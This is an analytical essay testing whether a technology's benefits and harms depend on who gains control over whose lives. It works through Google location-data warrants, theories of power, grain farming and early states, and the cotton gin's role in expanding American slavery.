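# Whether a new technology helps or harms depends on who gains control over whose life

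## The claim and how it can be tested

Historians, economists and philosophers have long disputed whether new technologies improve people's lives. One answer is that it depends on who gains control over whose life. Google's Location History, the service at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), illustrates this. It records a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around twenty metres, and many people who switch it on keep the record as a kind of journal. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, the police had no suspect and used the same records to look for one. They obtained a warrant for data on every phone that Google had located within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. The first batch covered 19 users, according to *The Supreme Court just limited police access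 to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026). Google eventually named three of them, and a grand jury charged one, Okello Chatrie, with the robbery. The justices ruled by six to three that the police had carried out a search in the constitutional sense, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The same location log on a phone helps its owner run his own life and gives the police power over him. The control thesis generalises from contrasts of this kind. It holds that a technology's benefits and harms depend mainly on whether it adds to people's control over their own lives or to some people's control over others.

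The claim matters most for what economists call general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, use the term for a technology that many sectors use as an input, that can keep improving, and whose improvement makes research in those sectors more productive. The electric motor is one of their examples. Steam-driven factories carried power from a central engine by belts and shafts, so machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Electric motors supplied power in small units, so manufacturers could rearrange the whole floor around the flow of work. Motors' share of installed horsepower in American manufacturing rose from under 5% around 1900 to over 80% by 1930. Much of the gain in productivity came from the new layouts rather than from cheaper power.

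That definition comes from a theory of economic growth and doesn't cover who benefits. A factory floor rearranged for efficiency may or may not suit the people who work on it. Some technologies that bear on the control thesis also don't meet the definition. The cotton gin did one job for one crop, and the contraceptive pill does little besides prevent pregnancy. But both changed who controlled whose life on a very large scale, so a test of the thesis can include them.

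### Power to act and power over people

The thesis requires a distinction between two meanings of "power". *The Technological Construction of Social Power* (Brey, 2007) separates "power to", the ability to bring about an outcome, from "power over", control of a person, thing or process. A woman with a car has the power to get to work, but her employer has power over her if he decides when she must leave.

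For power over people, a useful starting point is a definition from 1957. The political scientist Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A has power over B insofar as A can bring B to act as B otherwise would not. A bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they were going to do it anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction where most of it would have gone straight ahead does have power over the drivers. Dahl turned this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something when A acts to bring it about, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

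M = p₁ − p₂.

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M, the change in probability, is 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, M is zero.

A technology can raise M, for instance by letting an employer see whether a worker is idle, which makes a threat of dismissal more credible. It can also widen the range of things a person can demand, or increase the number of people he can demand them from. Dahl saw no valid way to combine these dimensions into one scale. He could get ten students to take a Friday afternoon examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying, and he thought the question of who had more power had no answer. This limits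 the control thesis, because nobody can add up "more control over others" and compare it across centuries. A claim about it has to specify control over whom, and in what.

Brey holds that freedom requires power over one's own life. A person gains this power by acquiring the means to pursue her goals, or by becoming better able to resist other people's power. Control over one's own life is the ability to choose among real options in work, family, movement, belief and speech, and to carry out the choice. It can come from controlling others, because power over other people, as Brey observes, usually empowers whoever holds it. A master with many servants, for example, has a great deal of say over how he spends his day. Almost any technology gives somebody more control over his own life, so the thesis is meaningful only if we specify whose control grows and at whose expense.

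Who gains control also depends largely on whether people can refuse. Brey describes a man whose three neighbours each offer him the same money to mow a lawn. He picks one, and nobody has exercised power over anybody. If one neighbour were the only employer around and the man had no other way to make a living, the same offer would give that neighbour power over him. Location History also raises the question of whether people could refuse. The government argued that users had chosen to turn it on. The U.S. Supreme Court found the argument meritless, partly because Google prompted people repeatedly and often warned that their devices would not work correctly without it.

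Another question is whether unused power counts. *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (Arnet, 2026) draws on the republican tradition in philosophy, in which a slave with a permissive master is still not free. One of Brey's examples applies this to technology. A village that replaces its well with running water is better off but now depends on the waterworks company, which may never exploit this. Dahl's formula can accommodate such cases in principle, since p₁ is the probability of compliance *if* A acts, but nobody can observe p₁ for a master who never gives the order. A historical test will therefore tend to detect the harm from power that people used and miss the risk from power they had but didn't use.

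Finally, power over others is sometimes good. Most people want the police to catch robbers. Brey accepts unequal power where there are good reasons for it, and reports a widely shared view that it should come from democratically elected institutions or from a contract people enter voluntarily. Supporters of the control thesis can treat policing as an exception, which weakens the thesis a little. They can also reply that police protect the victims' control over their own lives, but this reply is risky because, with enough ingenuity, it can be used against any counterexample.

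### Two readings of history

In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks what a chart of the average person's quality of life would look like if it started with the earliest humans. He judges historical events by their effects on the average person's options and capabilities, and on that person's health, safety and fulfilment, and he allows that the first could rise while the second fell. His best guess, made without much confidence, is that life got noticeably worse when farming began, followed no clear trend for thousands of years, and then improved fast after the Industrial Revolution to its highest point yet. He concludes that this improvement has lasted only a few hundred years, which is too short to show that science and technology reliably make life better.

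In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky takes seriously the possibility that people in that era were becoming "richer and more powerful, but not better-off". Incomes seem to have risen at some point before the year 0, in the form of larger buildings and better tools, while the existing records of child mortality and height look flat. The evidence is very thin, and his summary table lists mental health, use of time, friendship, job satisfaction and people's own assessment of their lives as "unknown".

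Karnofsky uses "empowerment" to mean roughly what humanity knows how to do, together with average income. That is different from a person's control over his own life, and Karnofsky thinks freedom probably declined with farming, even as technical capability grew. The control thesis implies such a decline if the new capability belonged mostly to rulers. We would also expect it if population growth used up the gains, and the flat trends in height and child mortality do not distinguish between the two explanations.

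A related argument is that who benefits from an invention, and how soon, depends on what it does first. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control protected people from disease more or less from the start, and refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles were useful to whoever had one. Inventions that mainly help production or coordination tend to favour people who are already powerful, and everyone else may wait generations for the benefit. Farming fed more people but worsened their health. Early writing served palaces, temples and tax collectors long before ordinary people read for pleasure. Iron made better ploughs but also better weapons, steam-powered industry came with crowded and deadly towns, and electronics brought surveillance along with the telephone. On this view, the long-run effects were good, but the harm to people who lived and died in the meantime still matters.

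This is suggestive, but five cases are very few, and the way they were chosen makes them weaker still. Farming and the factory prompted the argument, so they can hardly confirm it. ChatGPT supplied the other three, along with arguments that each at first did net harm to most of the people it affected. It was answering a question that asked for such arguments, and a chatbot will usually find them on request. Several classifications are also disputable. Iron tools helped farmers and craftsmen immediately. The printing press looks directly useful unless one counts the religious wars that followed it. The internet arguably reversed the order, since individuals gained first and large companies later.

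The argument from direct usefulness also bases its predictions on the kind of invention, while the control thesis bases them on who controls whom. Compulsory vaccination shows the difference. It is power over others in Dahl's sense, since it gets people to do what they otherwise would not, yet it saves the lives of some of the people it compels. Direct usefulness easily explains that benefit. Arnet lists antibiotics, seatbelts, sanitation and braille as nearly uncontroversial goods, and only braille, which lets blind people read for themselves, obviously gives people control over their own lives. One could answer that antibiotics add to control too, because people must be alive to control their lives. But then every life-saving invention would support the control thesis, whoever owns it and however they use it.

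### How the thesis can become empty

If "benefit" means more control over one's own life, the control thesis is true by definition, and no fact about farming or factories can confirm or refute it. Few people would define benefit this way explicitly. A more common mistake is to unintentionally include a judgement about control in what looks like a measure of well-being.

Karnofsky's chart is a good illustration because he is open about how he made it. He based it mostly on income per head, but he thought life before farming had been better than income alone would suggest. He therefore assumed that 75% of people then lived in nomadic and fairly equal societies, and counted this as worth a fourfold multiple of income. He calls the choice somewhat arbitrary, and it is reasonable for a rough sketch of human history. But the bonus is partly for living without chiefs and masters, so the drop in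 the curve is not independent evidence that losing control makes people worse off.

*Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps for users, asks only whether users will gain power and leaves open whether that is good for anyone. Its examples show why the second question needs a separate answer. An AI system could give a user the power to plan an attack. The right to be forgotten, which lets people have search results about themselves removed, gives them more control over their own lives at the expense of people who want to search or publish.

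A fair test therefore has to measure well-being by things other than control, such as health, length of life, income, safety, and how satisfied people are. This leaves out part of what matters to someone who thinks freedom is good in itself, even where it makes nobody healthier or happier. She may well be right about freedom, but hers is a moral view, and the control thesis is supposed to be a claim about causes.

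Researchers should use laws, ownership, prices and people's chances of leaving to judge who controlled whom before they look at how people fared. Otherwise they could too easily decide that a technology must have been liberating because its users did well.

### Questions for every case

The same questions apply to each technology. Who used it, and on whom? Could those people refuse it, leave or bargain without ruinous losses? Who gained and who lost, by measures other than control, and over what period?

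Even for Location History, the answers are mixed. The phone's owner uses it to track himself, Google uses it to track the owner, and the police use it to track whoever was near a crime. Owners could refuse in principle, but doing so was awkward. The credit union and its customers presumably gain when a robber goes to prison, while people who merely walked past lose some privacy and may never find out. The answers also depend on the period. According to Macdonald, Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It has since moved much of the data onto users' own devices, which could make such searches far harder, though the police can still get location data from other apps through legal demands or purchase. Control shifted twice in about a decade, while owners carried much the same sort of phone.

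Sometimes a new technology harms people without anyone clearly gaining control over their lives. Brey describes California's mechanical tomato harvester, which paid off best on large farms. Small farms could gain a little from the machine and still lose, because their bigger competitors could now sell at much lower prices. Nobody had to threaten or command the small farmers. If most of the harm from new technologies turned out to be of this sort, the control thesis would be wrong about the cause.

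The claim would also be in doubt if technologies that gave some people more control over others regularly left those others healthier, safer and longer-lived, without giving them more freedom in some other part of their lives. Compulsory vaccination may already be such a case. Because the claim is only about what "mainly" determines whether a technology helps or harms, a few exceptions would not refute it, but many would. It would also be refuted by many cases in which people gained control over their own lives and then lived no better, or lived better only with serious harm to their neighbours.

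The strongest evidence against the thesis would be two places that received the same technology and fared alike, even though they differed in who controlled it. Evidence nearly as strong would be outcomes that varied with something else while control stayed the same, such as income or the cost of the technology, which George Orwell thought decisive for weapons. Historians rarely get such clear comparisons, and the closest they come is usually a natural experiment, in which chance, geography or law exposes some people to a technology and leaves otherwise similar people without it. Without one, a good fit between the thesis and the story is weak evidence, because a historian can nearly always tell a story about rulers and subjects so that control explains the outcome.

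## Grain farming and the first states

Farming is a good first test of the control thesis because soil and climate, rather than rulers, largely determined which crops grew where. Some early farmers lived mainly on cereals such as wheat, rice and maize, and others on roots and tubers such as yams, taro and cassava. Both kinds of crop can feed a large population, but they differ in how easily an outsider can take them.

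A field of wheat ripens all at once. The farmer has to cut it within a short time and live on the stored grain until the next harvest, so for months her family's food sits in one place, dry, compact and easy to count. Cassava can stay in the ground until she wants to eat it, at any time of year, and it rots soon after she digs it up. Tubers are also about 70% water, so a cartload of them holds much less food than a cartload of grain. Grain is therefore far more appropriable than cassava, meaning that someone else can find, measure and take it far more easily.

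### What a tax collector can take

Imagine two villages of 100 people each, one growing grain and the other cassava. Each produces 100 rations a year, and a ration feeds one person for a year, so neither has any surplus. A tax collector with a few armed men visits the grain village just after the harvest, finds close to 100 rations in the barns and carts away 20. In the cassava village he finds only what people have dug in the past three days, which is about 0.8 of a ration. To collect 20, he would have to make about 25 trips and get each load home before it rotted. He could order the villagers to dig more, but he would need men to watch them work, and the roots would still spoil.

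The collector can keep taxing the grain village even though it starts with nothing to spare. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) explain why in *The Origin of the State*. After he takes the 20 rations, some villagers starve, leave or have fewer children. Those who remain have more land each, so they produce more per head. Suppose that 70 people on the same fields can grow 90 rations. They eat 70 and the collector takes the other 20, a surplus that exists only because the tax has reduced the population. This can go on indefinitely.

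In this example, the 70 people eat as well as the 100 did before. The lasting effect of the tax is that there are fewer villagers, and their skeletons might show no sign of the tax.

### Surplus or storage

The older theory, which goes back to Adam Smith, holds that farming raised output and so created a food surplus that could support rulers, soldiers and craftsmen. On this view, the most productive land should have produced the strongest states. Mayshar and colleagues doubt that higher output would have left a surplus. Hunter-gatherers also got better at finding food over the millennia, and apparently their numbers grew until they were eating all of the extra food. Farming developed slowly enough for the same thing to happen.

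To test the two theories, the economists began with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of 1,267 societies, most of which observers described in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It grades political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that lived mainly on cereals ranked about 0.7 of a level higher than the rest. This could be because rulers made people plant grain, so Mayshar and colleagues looked at what the land could grow instead of what people planted. They used the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's estimates of the yields possible in each climate to calculate how many more calories a hectare would produce if planted with the best cereal rather than the best root or tuber.

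In the simplest version of the analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in this cereal advantage made a society about 21 percentage points likelier to live on cereals, and raised its hierarchy by about a quarter of a level. If the land affected hierarchy only through the choice of crop, dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of growing cereals:

0.245 ÷ 0.209 ≈ 1.17 levels.

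That is a little more than the step from a large chiefdom to a state. The estimate falls to about 0.8 with a long list of controls. Land productivity made no measurable difference once the analysis included cereals. Cereal growers also bore heavier taxes, though only 56 societies had usable records of taxation.

It is hard to show with these data alone that land affected states only through the crop grown on it. Many diseases thrive in the tropics, as tubers do, and could hold back states for reasons unrelated to food. Mayshar and colleagues therefore looked at where the wild relatives of crops grew. They scored the territory of each present-day country from 0 to 1 for how far a state had developed there by AD 450, and the average was 0.38. Territories with wild relatives of cereals but not of tubers scored about 0.5 higher than territories with neither. Territories with both scored no higher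 than those with neither, as one would expect if farmers who had a choice preferred tubers, which were harder to take from them.

The closest thing to a natural experiment came after Columbus, when crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions. Before 1500, the Americas had cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes, but maize was their only major cereal. The Old World had the other main cereals, but yams were the only one of the four most important roots and tubers it had. The exchange changed each country's cereal advantage, meaning how much more food its land could yield from cereals than from roots and tubers. Mayshar and colleagues compared each of 151 present-day countries with its own past between 1000 and 1950. A rise of one standard deviation in the cereal advantage raised the index of statehood by about 0.19, while more productive land had no clear effect. Before 1500, statehood had developed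 in much the same way in countries that later gained a large cereal advantage as in the others.

But most of the rise in hierarchy came in the sixteenth century, whereas Mayshar and colleagues date the adoption of American crops in Europe and Africa to the seventeenth. Spain also conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century, which could have raised the index there whatever people planted. Leaving out the periods when countries were colonies or protectorates cut the estimate by about a third, but it remained statistically significant.

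### How well the result holds up

The evidence from the *Ethnographic Atlas* is more fragile than it first looked. In a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reran that part of the analysis and got almost identical figures. They then tried other reasonable analytical choices. Capping the top 3% of values for the cereal advantage halved the main estimate, which was no longer statistically significant. When they left out societies that did not farm, hierarchy rose with reliance on farming of any kind, and cereals no longer had a clear effect of their own. In one version that controlled for climate zones, hierarchy was associated with productive land rather than cereals, as the older theory would predict.

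The effects of good cereal land and good land in general are hard to separate, partly because the two usually coincide. The correlation between the two measures is almost 0.8, so a small change in method can shift the apparent effect from one to the other. Cook and colleagues did not re-examine the evidence on wild crops, ancient cities or the Atlantic exchange.

Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages to estimate the order in which farming practices, taxes, writing and states appeared. Grain farming most likely came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause, which weakens the view that states could form only after it produced a surplus. A language tree is only a rough guide to ancestry, and grain farming could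 have come before states without causing them. It probably did make states easier to build, but how much easier is far less certain.

### Scott's grain states and the archaeology

According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), the political scientist James Scott argues in *Against the Grain* that intensive grain farming suited the states that oppressed the cultivators rather than the cultivators themselves. He points out that history records no cassava, yam or breadfruit states. There were no lentil or chickpea states either, although both crops store well. Mayshar and colleagues suggest that this may be because such crops are less seasonal, so people didn't have to store large amounts for months.

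In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, Opie and Atkinson explain Scott's view that the first states were in effect protection rackets and that officials adopted writing to keep track of the taxes. Their own results support the point about writing, which was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes.

Archaeological finds cast doubt on the idea that grain led directly to oppression. People in the Near East were sowing wild grain by around 9000 BC, more than five thousand years before the first Mesopotamian city-states. At Çatalhöyük, a dense settlement in what is now Turkey, households stored their grain in their own homes between about 7500 and 6000 BC. Grain alone therefore cannot have been enough to produce a state.

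Early leaders may also have been useful. The archaeologists Kuijt and Finlayson reported a large communal storage pit in the Jordan Valley from about 9000 BC. Somebody had to oversee such a store, keep out damp and rodents, and share out the food. Another archaeologist, Halstead, saw central stores as insurance against bad harvests. Neither explanation depends on taxation, and Mayshar and colleagues accept that their statistics cannot show which mechanism linked cereals to hierarchy. But differences between houses and between graves suggest that some families were already passing on wealth by then. An overseer who starts out useful can become hard to remove once he controls everyone's food, so the accounts of leaders as useful managers and as tax collectors may describe different stages of the same history.

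### Did farmers live worse?

The control thesis needs evidence about well-being as well as about rulers and taxes. For early farmers, most evidence about well-being comes from skeletons. Archaeologists estimate height from the long bones and look for signs of disease and poor nutrition in bones and teeth. Early farmers were often shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them and had worse teeth. According to Slate Star Codex's summary of Scott, hunter-gatherers who survived childhood usually reached old age, while farmers suffered from disease, war and dangerous forced labour.

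Researchers disagree about how to interpret such remains. A disease marks the bones only if the patient lives with it for some time, so a cemetery full of damaged skeletons may mean that people were surviving illnesses that had killed their ancestors quickly. Length of life is harder to judge than height, because the age of an older adult is difficult to tell from bones, and because a fast-growing population has more children to bury even if each child's chances are no worse than before. Height depends on ancestry as well as diet. In much of Europe the first farmers were migrants, and part of the height difference between them and local hunter-gatherers may have been inherited.

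Even a clear decline in health would not necessarily support the control thesis. Crowded villages, a narrow diet and close contact with animals would make people ill whether or not anyone ruled them. Farming came thousands of years before states, so states cannot have caused harm that began with the first crops. A better test would compare grain farmers before and after they came under a state, or grain farmers with equally settled tuber farmers. It would have to track population size as well as height, because taxation may have reduced the population without making the survivors shorter.

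### What rulers gave in return

Stored grain attracted raiders as well as tax collectors, so rulers may have helped farmers by keeping raiders away. Mayshar and colleagues examine this with a mathematical model in which farmers divide their land between cereals and tubers, which nobody can steal or tax. If there is no ruler, people turn to raiding until it yields no more than foraging. A ruler taxes the farmers and prevents the raids.

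In the model, the ruler cares only about revenue, yet farmers are better off under him than among raiders. He can commit to a tax low enough to make cereals worth planting. He also hires tax collectors only as long as they bring in more than they cost, so fewer people live by taking grain than would without him. This result depends on the ruler keeping his promise and stopping the raids completely. Mayshar and colleagues offer no statistical evidence about raiding, so the model shows only that protection could have left farmers better off despite the tax.

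New Guinea gives some idea of life without such a ruler. People there took up farming at about the same time as the Egyptians, but they grew bananas, taro and yams, and no complex hierarchy developed. Harvests and population rose substantially after the sweet potato arrived in the seventeenth century, but the highlands remained politically fragmented. Highlanders had no kings or tax collectors, but tribal warfare was endemic, and the control thesis has to account for that violence as well.

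Protection therefore probably benefited farmers in many places. But much of the danger existed because they stored grain, and they could seldom refuse the protection and keep what they would have paid in tax.

### Who could refuse

Farmers often understood the advantage of crops that were hard to take. During the Dutch wars of the late sixteenth century, villagers along the Spanish army's route learned they could survive its requisitions by leaving potatoes in the ground, since soldiers preferred to empty barns. In Malawi today, many women, especially single women, grow bitter, toxic cassava even though it takes more work to prepare, because thieves are less likely to steal it. In the Congo region, a Bushong leader promoted maize in the seventeenth century and turned a tribal society into a kingdom. The Lele, who lived across the river in the same environment, avoided cereals and resisted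 subjection.

Farmers could also move away if they had somewhere to go. The anthropologist Carneiro argued in 1970 that defeated villagers in the Amazon could flee and live about as well elsewhere, while those in Peru were hemmed in by mountains, desert and sea. *The Origins of States* describes how Schönholzer and François tested a similar idea by comparing the productivity of each area with that of the land around it. States were much more likely to form where good land had poor land on all sides, as in the Nile valley. This supports the part of the control thesis about the ability to refuse, but it also makes the crop less important, because the same grain gave a ruler less power over people who could easily leave.

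People who sowed grain around 9000 BC could not have foreseen taxes or kings, and farming could spread through competition between groups even if it made individuals worse off. Some later rulers, like the Bushong leader, deliberately encouraged grain farming. By then many farming families had gained a larger food supply but lost much of their ability to refuse whoever controlled the stores. This fits the control thesis well as an account of power, but the evidence that the loss made them less healthy or shortened their lives is much weaker.

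In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive roots and tubers "a curse of plenty" because they prevented states from emerging and held back economic development. If he is right, the crops that best protected people from rulers also left those people's descendants poorer, which is a further difficulty for the control thesis. This link to modern poverty is an inference, since he and his colleagues tested how cereals affected hierarchy, not present-day incomes. Supporters of the thesis can also reply that the gains came thousands of years later, too late for a farmer who lost a fifth of her harvest to an early king.

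## The cotton gin and American slavery

People grew grain for thousands of years before there were states to tax it, but in the American South, power over the workers came before the new technology. Planters already owned the people who farmed their land when Eli Whitney, a young Yale graduate staying on a Georgia plantation, built a new machine for cleaning cotton in 1793.

Cotton fibres grow around seeds, which have to come out before spinning. Long-staple cotton has smooth seeds that separate easily, but in the South it grew only near the coast. Short-staple cotton grew across much of the region, but its fuzzy seeds cling to the fibre. Cleaning a pound of it by hand could take a worker many hours, according to the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies*. In Whitney's gin, wire teeth on a turning cylinder pulled the cotton through slits too narrow for the seeds, and a rotating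 brush swept the fibre off the teeth. One small gin could clean about fifty pounds a day.

Whitney's gin was less revolutionary than a comparison with hand cleaning suggests, because other gins already existed. The historian Ariel Ron writes in Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* (2025) that people in India and China had squeezed the seeds out between rollers for centuries, and that American planters did the same. Whitney claimed that his gin made a worker fifty times as productive. Ron thinks this is exaggerated but says even a tenth of that gain would have mattered. The new gin also tore the fibres, so some growers kept their roller gins for decades.

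### How saving labour raised the demand for labour

Suppose a district produces 1,000 pounds of clean cotton a year. Growing and picking enough for 100 pounds takes 40 days of field work, and a worker can clean one pound a day by hand or fifty with a gin. (The field work figure is invented, but the cleaning rates are close to the usual estimates.) Without gins, the district needs 400 days of field work and 1,000 days of cleaning, or 1,400 in all. With gins, cleaning takes 20 days and the total drops to 420. If planters kept growing the same amount of cotton, the gin would save 70% of the labour.

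But the gin also makes cotton much cheaper to produce. Whitney valued a man's labour at 20 cents a day in an 1812 petition to Congress, transcribed in DocsTeach's *Eli Whitney's Request to Renew his Cotton Gin Patent*. At that rate, a pound costs 28 cents to produce with hand cleaning and 8.4 cents with a gin. Cotton was worth 25 to 33 cents a pound in the early 1790s, according to Denison Olmsted's memoir of Whitney (1846), excerpted in *Enormous Growth of Cotton in America*. A crop that had barely covered its costs therefore becomes very profitable, and planters sow it on far more land. If output rises tenfold, the district needs 4,000 days in the fields and 200 days of cleaning, three times as much labour as before the gin.

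More generally, let f be the days of field work per pound, and let c₁ and c₂ be the days of cleaning per pound before and after the invention. Total labour rises if output grows by a factor of more than

(f + c₁) ÷ (f + c₂) = 1.40 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 3.3.

Demand for field labour rises with any increase in output at all, because the gin does nothing to speed up planting or picking.

When employers compete for free workers, they have to offer higher wages. An enslaved woman had no wage to raise, so the extra demand raised her sale price instead. A buyer would pay roughly the present value of what he expected to earn from her work in the years ahead, after the cost of keeping her. If he expected $40 a year and the interest rate was 10%, she was worth about $400 to him, ignoring aging and death. If cotton doubled the yearly sum to $80, her price doubled to $800, and none of the increase went to her. The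 higher price also gave an owner in Virginia, where tobacco had exhausted the soil, a reason to sell her to a cotton planter in Mississippi.

### Cotton and slavery from 1790 to 1860

Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves* reproduces the historian Lewis Gray's estimates of cotton output up to 1830. UNCG Libraries' *The Cotton Kingdom and Cotton Production in the Deep South* gives an output figure for 1860. The numbers of enslaved people below come from *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004), in the National Archives' Prologue Magazine.

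| Year | Cotton output in bales | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,135 | 697,624 |
| 1810 | 177,638 | 1,191,362 |
| 1860 | 3,841,000 | nearly 4 million |

Bales also got heavier, from about 300 pounds in 1790 to more than 400 later, so cotton production grew more than the table shows. The gin was only part of the reason the number of enslaved people rose. Children of enslaved mothers were enslaved from birth, and the enslaved population would have grown without any new crop.

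The prices paid for enslaved people are better evidence of cotton's effect on slavery. In *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, Olmstead and Rhode (2008) calculate that the price of enslaved men in their prime rose by 1.9% a year after inflation between 1804 and 1860, nearly tripling. The enslaved population grew by 2.4% a year over the same period, and for prices to rise despite that growth, demand must have grown even faster. The price of cotton itself fell by 0.5% a year.

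Owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the Upper South to the Lower South between 1790 and 1860, according to a common estimate repeated in the study guide Fiveable. This rough figure may include people who moved with their owners as well as those traders bought and sold. The trade routinely separated husbands from wives and parents from children, and those who stayed behind lived with the threat of sale.

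Cotton planters also wanted land that belonged to Native nations. In the 1830s the U.S. government expelled the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Muscogee and Seminole from the Southeast, and white landowners took over much of the best cotton country. According to the Eli Whitney Museum, at least 60,000 people made the journey west, and more than 8,000 of them died on the way.

### The gin's share of the boom

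Economic historians give Whitney less credit than schoolbooks do. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that his machine raised the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day by as much as 10 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate. That is a substantial jump, but American cotton output was already growing fast before 1793 and continued on much the same path afterwards. Whitney's business partner, Phineas Miller, told the story of a single machine rescuing a failing Southern economy to help win a patent case in court, as Ron explains.

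Ron thinks that demand from Britain's mechanised textile mills drove the expansion far more than any method of cleaning cotton did. He notes that the United States had become Britain's largest supplier by 1802, which he considers too early for Whitney's gin to have had much effect. His timing is hard to reconcile with the evidence in AI Impacts that most plantations had one of the new gins within about five years. A steady trend also doesn't show that the gin was unimportant, since growth might have slowed without it. The safest conclusion is that British demand made a better way to clean cotton very valuable, and that Whitney's was the one most planters adopted.

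The average amount of cotton an enslaved person picked in a day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. The gin can't explain this increase, because people still picked every boll by hand. Olmstead and Rhode collected the records of 142 plantations, with 704,800 daily observations of 6,200 enslaved people. They tested several explanations and concluded that better varieties of cotton probably accounted for most of the increase. Planters bred these varieties partly from large-bolled Mexican plants, which were easier to pick.

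New land contributed about as much to productivity growth as improvements on existing land. In *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (2010), Olmstead and Rhode find that output per worker in cotton rose fourfold between 1800 and 1860, and that by 1840 it was twice as high in the newer cotton regions as in the older ones. They attribute half of the rise in the economy as a whole to workers producing more within each region, and half to the movement of labour between regions. Much of that movement was the forced migration of enslaved people.

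Other accounts attribute the rise in picking to violence. Searchable Museum's *King Cotton* cites higher quotas and "the terror of the whip". Planters used both, but they already had whips in 1801, so violence can account for a fourfold increase only if it became much more effective over time. Better seed and violence are also compatible explanations. A better plant lets a picker gather the same weight in less time, but under slavery her owner decided whether she stopped early or picked more, and the recorded daily weight went up. Better seed could be the main reason that pickers gathered more, while coercion explains why they got so little of the benefit.

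### Did Whitney hope to reduce slavery?

According to a popular story, Whitney expected his gin to weaken slavery. Prologue Magazine reports that he thought less manual work "might spell an end for slavery", but gives no source. The American Battlefield Trust's *Eli Whitney* adds that he hoped planters would free the people who had been picking out seeds.

Whitney's writings suggest a different motive. In a letter to his father in September 1793, printed in *Correspondence of Eli Whitney*, he recalled that several gentlemen at the plantation had agreed that a cleaning machine would be a great thing for the country and for its inventor. Miller offered to pay the costs and split the profits. Whitney discussed the money he might make, and wrote that the machine would save labour "without throwing any class of People out of business". His 1812 petition gives much the same account of how he began.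 He also described the gin to Thomas Jefferson, in a letter that PBS's *Eli Whitney's cotton gin* dates to November 1793. In the wording Olmsted preserves, Whitney reported that cleaning fifty pounds a day was "the stated task of one negro".

There is no good evidence for the story that Whitney hoped to end slavery. None of these documents mentions such a hope, though he may have kept quiet about it because he was seeking favours from slaveholders. But he and Miller planned to clean planters' cotton in return for a share of the crop, so they stood to earn more as plantations grew.

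### Unforeseen effects or existing power?

*"Cotton Gin" AI Risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepts the story about Whitney's hopes, though its argument doesn't depend on his motives. It uses the gin to argue that a technology can do great harm without concentrating power. It claims that the gains from the gin were no more centralised than those from earlier crops. It also claims that the damage came through growing cotton rather than cleaning it, and that growing was no more centralised after 1793 than before. Finally, it argues that more cotton growing would have been harmful however widely people shared power. On this view the gin is a lesson in economics, in which prices changed, people responded, and the result was the opposite of what a well-meaning inventor might expect.

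The history of the patent supports part of this argument. Whitney and Miller wanted to run all the gins themselves, but the machine was easy to copy. People broke into the building where Whitney kept it and carried it off, and planters were soon using their own versions. Whitney never controlled the technology, and its rapid spread among thousands of independent planters did not protect the people they owned.

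Some people can have a great deal of control over others even when power isn't very centralised. If a thousand planters each own twenty people, power is spread widely among the planters, but the 20,000 people they own still can't refuse their orders. In Dahl's terms, a planter's order already changed what an enslaved person did about as much as an order could, so the gin could do little to increase planters' power. It made that power more profitable, so planters wanted to buy more people and sent them farther away.

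Supporters of the control thesis therefore have to word it carefully. If a technology does harm only when it creates new power over others, the gin is a counterexample, because the law had given planters that power long before. The thesis fits the case if it also covers technologies that make existing power more profitable to use. That extension is reasonable, but it makes prediction harder. To foresee the gin's effects, an observer in 1793 would have needed to know that British mills would buy almost any amount of cotton and that nobody could mechanise the picking, as well as who owned whom.

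The post's third claim is the weakest, because extra demand for labour can be good for workers who are free to bargain over it. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes a case from the same industry in the same years. Machines in Britain made it far cheaper to spin cotton into yarn, which created more work for the weavers who turned the yarn into cloth by hand at home. From about 1780 to 1800 that work was plentiful and well paid. As with the gin, a machine saved labour at one step and raised the demand for it at another. British weavers earned more, at least until power looms arrived, while enslaved field workers became more expensive to buy. The two groups differed in many other ways, so this is not a natural experiment, but it does show that this mechanism alone need not harm anyone.

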